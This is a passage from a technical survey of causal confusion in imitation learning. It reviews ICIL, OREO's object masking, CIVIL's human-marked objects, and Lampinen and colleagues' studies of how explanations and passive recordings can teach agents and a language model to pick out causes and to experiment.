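*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) applied the invariance idea to demonstrations. The method, ICIL, splits each observation into a part that all environments share and a part specific to one environment, and the policy uses only the shared part. During training, a classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared part, and the network learns to prevent this. Another penalty discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

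Bica and colleagues tested invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL) on several tasks, including CartPole, where the policy normally receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. They added copies of the last three inputs, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test, they multiplied the copies by a random factor between −1 and 1. With 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment, ICIL consistently did better in the test than behavioral cloning and the other methods. Cloning relied on the copies and failed when the multiplier changed.

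The two training environments are more alike than they look, because CartPole has only two actions, pushing left and pushing right, and doubling an input rarely changes which push is better. A policy that used the copies and ignored the originals could therefore do well in both environments, then push the wrong way when the factor was negative. ICIL can distinguish the two environments because the doubled copies are more spread out. Adding a training environment with a negative factor would probably have kept ordinary cloning from relying on the copies too.

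Bica and colleagues also trained policies to predict when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added 20 variables that matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. Because the decision was yes or no, a policy could predict it well in training by choosing the opposite of an added variable, but that rule would be wrong 80% of the time in the test. ICIL agreed with the doctors on 85.5% of test decisions, compared with 78.3% for cloning and 79.1% for cloning with an IRM penalty. Cloning evidently didn't rely on the added variables for most patients, or its accuracy would have been far lower.

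Bica and colleagues found that adding the IRM penalty to existing methods generally didn't help and made training less stable. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), the penalty raised average rewards on simulated robots, but the learner also practised in the environment.

### Hiding objects at random

When all the recordings come from one environment, engineers can create some variety by hiding parts of the input during training. This adds the assumption that the policy shouldn't depend entirely on any one part, but it doesn't identify which part is the wrong cue. Bansal and colleagues used a form of this method in ChauffeurNet, randomly dropping the car's past positions.

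Ordinary dropout switches off individual units at random, which rarely hides a whole object. If a printed digit covers four units and each has a 50% chance of being off, all four are off in only one of 16 training steps. OREO, the method in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, first trains a network to assign one of 512 codes to each part of an image, so that similar objects usually share a code. It then hides all parts with the same code together, so a digit with a single code disappears in half of the training steps.

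The table gives scores on the 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score:

| Training method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout of single units | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Dropout of square blocks | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| Shifting the image at random | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

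OREO beat plain cloning in 25 of the 27 games. The median rose much less than the mean, so a few games account for much of the improvement. In Enduro, for example, the score rose from 241 to 523. Shifting the image achieved nearly half of OREO's gain in the mean, even though it hides neither the digit nor anything else important. Some of OREO's benefit may therefore come from general protection against overfitting.

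Hiding inputs at random can increase reliance on a cue. In the two-input braking model, hiding each input in half of the training steps raises the final weight on the light from 2.3 to 4.6, because the light is the best available predictor when the pedestrian is hidden. At a training time of 1,000,000, the pedestrian signal then needs 35% of its normal strength to outweigh the light, compared with 19% without hiding.

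That model receives the pedestrian as a ready-made input, while an Atari policy must first learn to detect the important objects. Masking may help mainly with this detection. In Enduro, the plain clone's image network responded mostly to the scoreboard and a small area around the player's car, while the OREO network also responded to approaching cars.

### Asking people to mark what matters

A demonstrator often knows which objects matter and can tell the learner in a few seconds. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this and illustrates it with a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl.

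If the cup is always 20 cm to the right of the bowl, a policy that reaches for the cup, one that reaches 20 cm to the right of the bowl, and one that averages those two positions all give the same action in every demonstration. If someone then moves only the bowl, by 30 cm, the three policies miss the cup by 0, 30 and 15 cm. Similarly, suppose a linear policy has correct weights W, and V is any set of weights whose output is zero on every recorded input. Then W + V fits any number of such demonstrations exactly as well as W does.

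(Dai and colleagues also claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their own formula for the uncertainty in each weight implies that the total squared error is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of samples, so the growth is only linear.)

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names objects aloud while demonstrating. The software blacks out the rest of each image and trains a policy on what remains. It also trains the network to output the markers' positions. A separate network then learns to extract the same features from unmasked images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

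Ten people each taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on ordinary demonstrations and five on CIVIL. In that time, each person gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with CIVIL's markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data (15 demonstrations for cloning and 13 for CIVIL). CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time and cloning about 40%, over nine test arrangements and three training runs. The test was small, and eight of the ten people had used robots before, but the comparison was fair because the time spent on markers counted towards the five minutes.

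In other experiments with the robot arm, the researchers planted cues. For instance, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press in the training demonstrations, but in the tests the cup could be elsewhere. CIVIL did better than two other methods that use information about the relevant objects, one taking it from image segments and the other from spoken instructions.

A simulated block-picking task gave more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret. The demonstrations had the block on the left or right of the table. After training on 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also trained on an equal amount of "play data", images of randomly arranged scenes with the relevant objects marked. The cloned policy wasn't trained on these scenes, which probably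 included blocks in the middle of the table.

### When the person is wrong

Dai and colleagues assume that the teacher identifies the right objects. If the teacher marks the bowl and forgets the cup, the software blacks out the cup except where it falls inside the bowl's box. The policy then learns to reach to the right of the bowl, which fits the demonstrations perfectly. Plain cloning might have learned to use the cup, but more demonstrations with the same marks can't correct this policy, because the masked images no longer show the cup.

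Omitting a true cause is easier to notice when no other cue can substitute for it. In another of the simulated tasks, the robot opens a drawer when a light bulb is on and moves a sliding door when it is off. If the teacher marks the drawer and door but not the bulb, the policy can only guess which to move. Its guesses will often differ from the demonstrations, and this will show up as error on held-out data.

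A team can also remove the wrong cue. For example, hiding the speedometer does not correct a policy that relies on the brake light. Engineers could therefore test a person's marks before relying on them, by moving each marked object separately and checking that the person would still act on it in the same way. This requires a few new situations, but far fewer than testing every object in the room.

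### Reasons that choose between equal explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested what an agent learns when only an explanation distinguishes one cue from another. The agent, in a simulated room, earned a reward for choosing the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

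Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also had to predict a sentence explaining each choice, and each agent's sentences always mentioned the same feature, such as the object's unique shape. In the test, which included no explanations, these agents chose by the feature in their training explanations more than 85% of the time, whether that was colour, shape or texture. Each version had three training runs.

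Choosing one of three equally good features takes about 1.6 bits of information, which the explanations supplied. To predict an explanation, the network had to represent the feature it named, and the part that chose actions used the same internal representation. But the explanations didn't force the agent to use that feature. It could in principle have predicted "uniquely square" correctly and still chosen by colour.

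This is also good evidence that agents would follow a mistaken explanation. All three features earned the same reward, so none of the explanations was more correct than the others, and the agents followed whichever one they got. If shape had been the real reason and the teacher had said colour, training would have looked the same. The explanations came from a program that named the same feature every time. People who give inconsistent reasons might have less influence, whether their reasons are right or wrong.

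These agents learned by reinforcement learning, so they could try different actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* with agents that only imitated recordings of an expert. The imitating agents also chose by whichever feature their explanations had named. Explanations can therefore resolve the ambiguity in a fixed set of demonstrations without the agent practising or querying an expert.

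### Learning to experiment from recordings

The 2023 paper also contains the main counterexample to the view that passive data can teach only correlations. Its central experiment uses five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. The agent first gets five steps to set variables and watch what happens. It is then given a variable to maximize and has to choose what to set.

An agent learned only by behavioural cloning, from recordings of an expert that set each variable in turn, worked out how the variables affected one another and then chose the best action. In all the training episodes, variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D had the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to discover this. It achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating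 whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

Setting every variable in turn is a fixed routine, so a cloned agent can copy it in a system it has never seen. This gives the agent the same kind of evidence that the expert had, and the recordings contain many examples of turning that evidence into an action. In a harder version with ten variables, a signal indicated which five mattered. The agent learned to test only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

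This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. The recordings contain interventions and their results, so they aren't purely observational, and the agent performs new interventions when deployed. The expert also starts each episode without knowing the links. Everything it later acts on is in the history that the learner also sees, so the guarantee for cloning with fully observed inputs can apply. In the causal bandit, by contrast, the expert knows the correct arm from the start, so its recordings don't show how to find it.

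Ordinary driving recordings are closer to the bandit. Drivers rarely tap the brake just to see whether a light comes on, so a learner has few such experiments to copy. A policy can also learn to experiment and still rely on a spurious cue when it acts on the results. Training here used unlimited new episodes with varied causal links, which is much more variety than most demonstration datasets have.

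Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described an odd-one-out task in words and gave the model four worked examples in which the relevant feature was, say, colour or shape. The model then had to experiment to discover that the relevant feature in a new case was texture. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Text written by people, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing software, contains many experiments with their results and reasons, so a model can learn from interventions it never made.

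The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The systems they studied were small and had no feedback loops. The agent must also be free to experiment once it is deployed, which is reasonable for a program that can rerun a test, but a self-driving car can't safely experiment with not braking for pedestrians.
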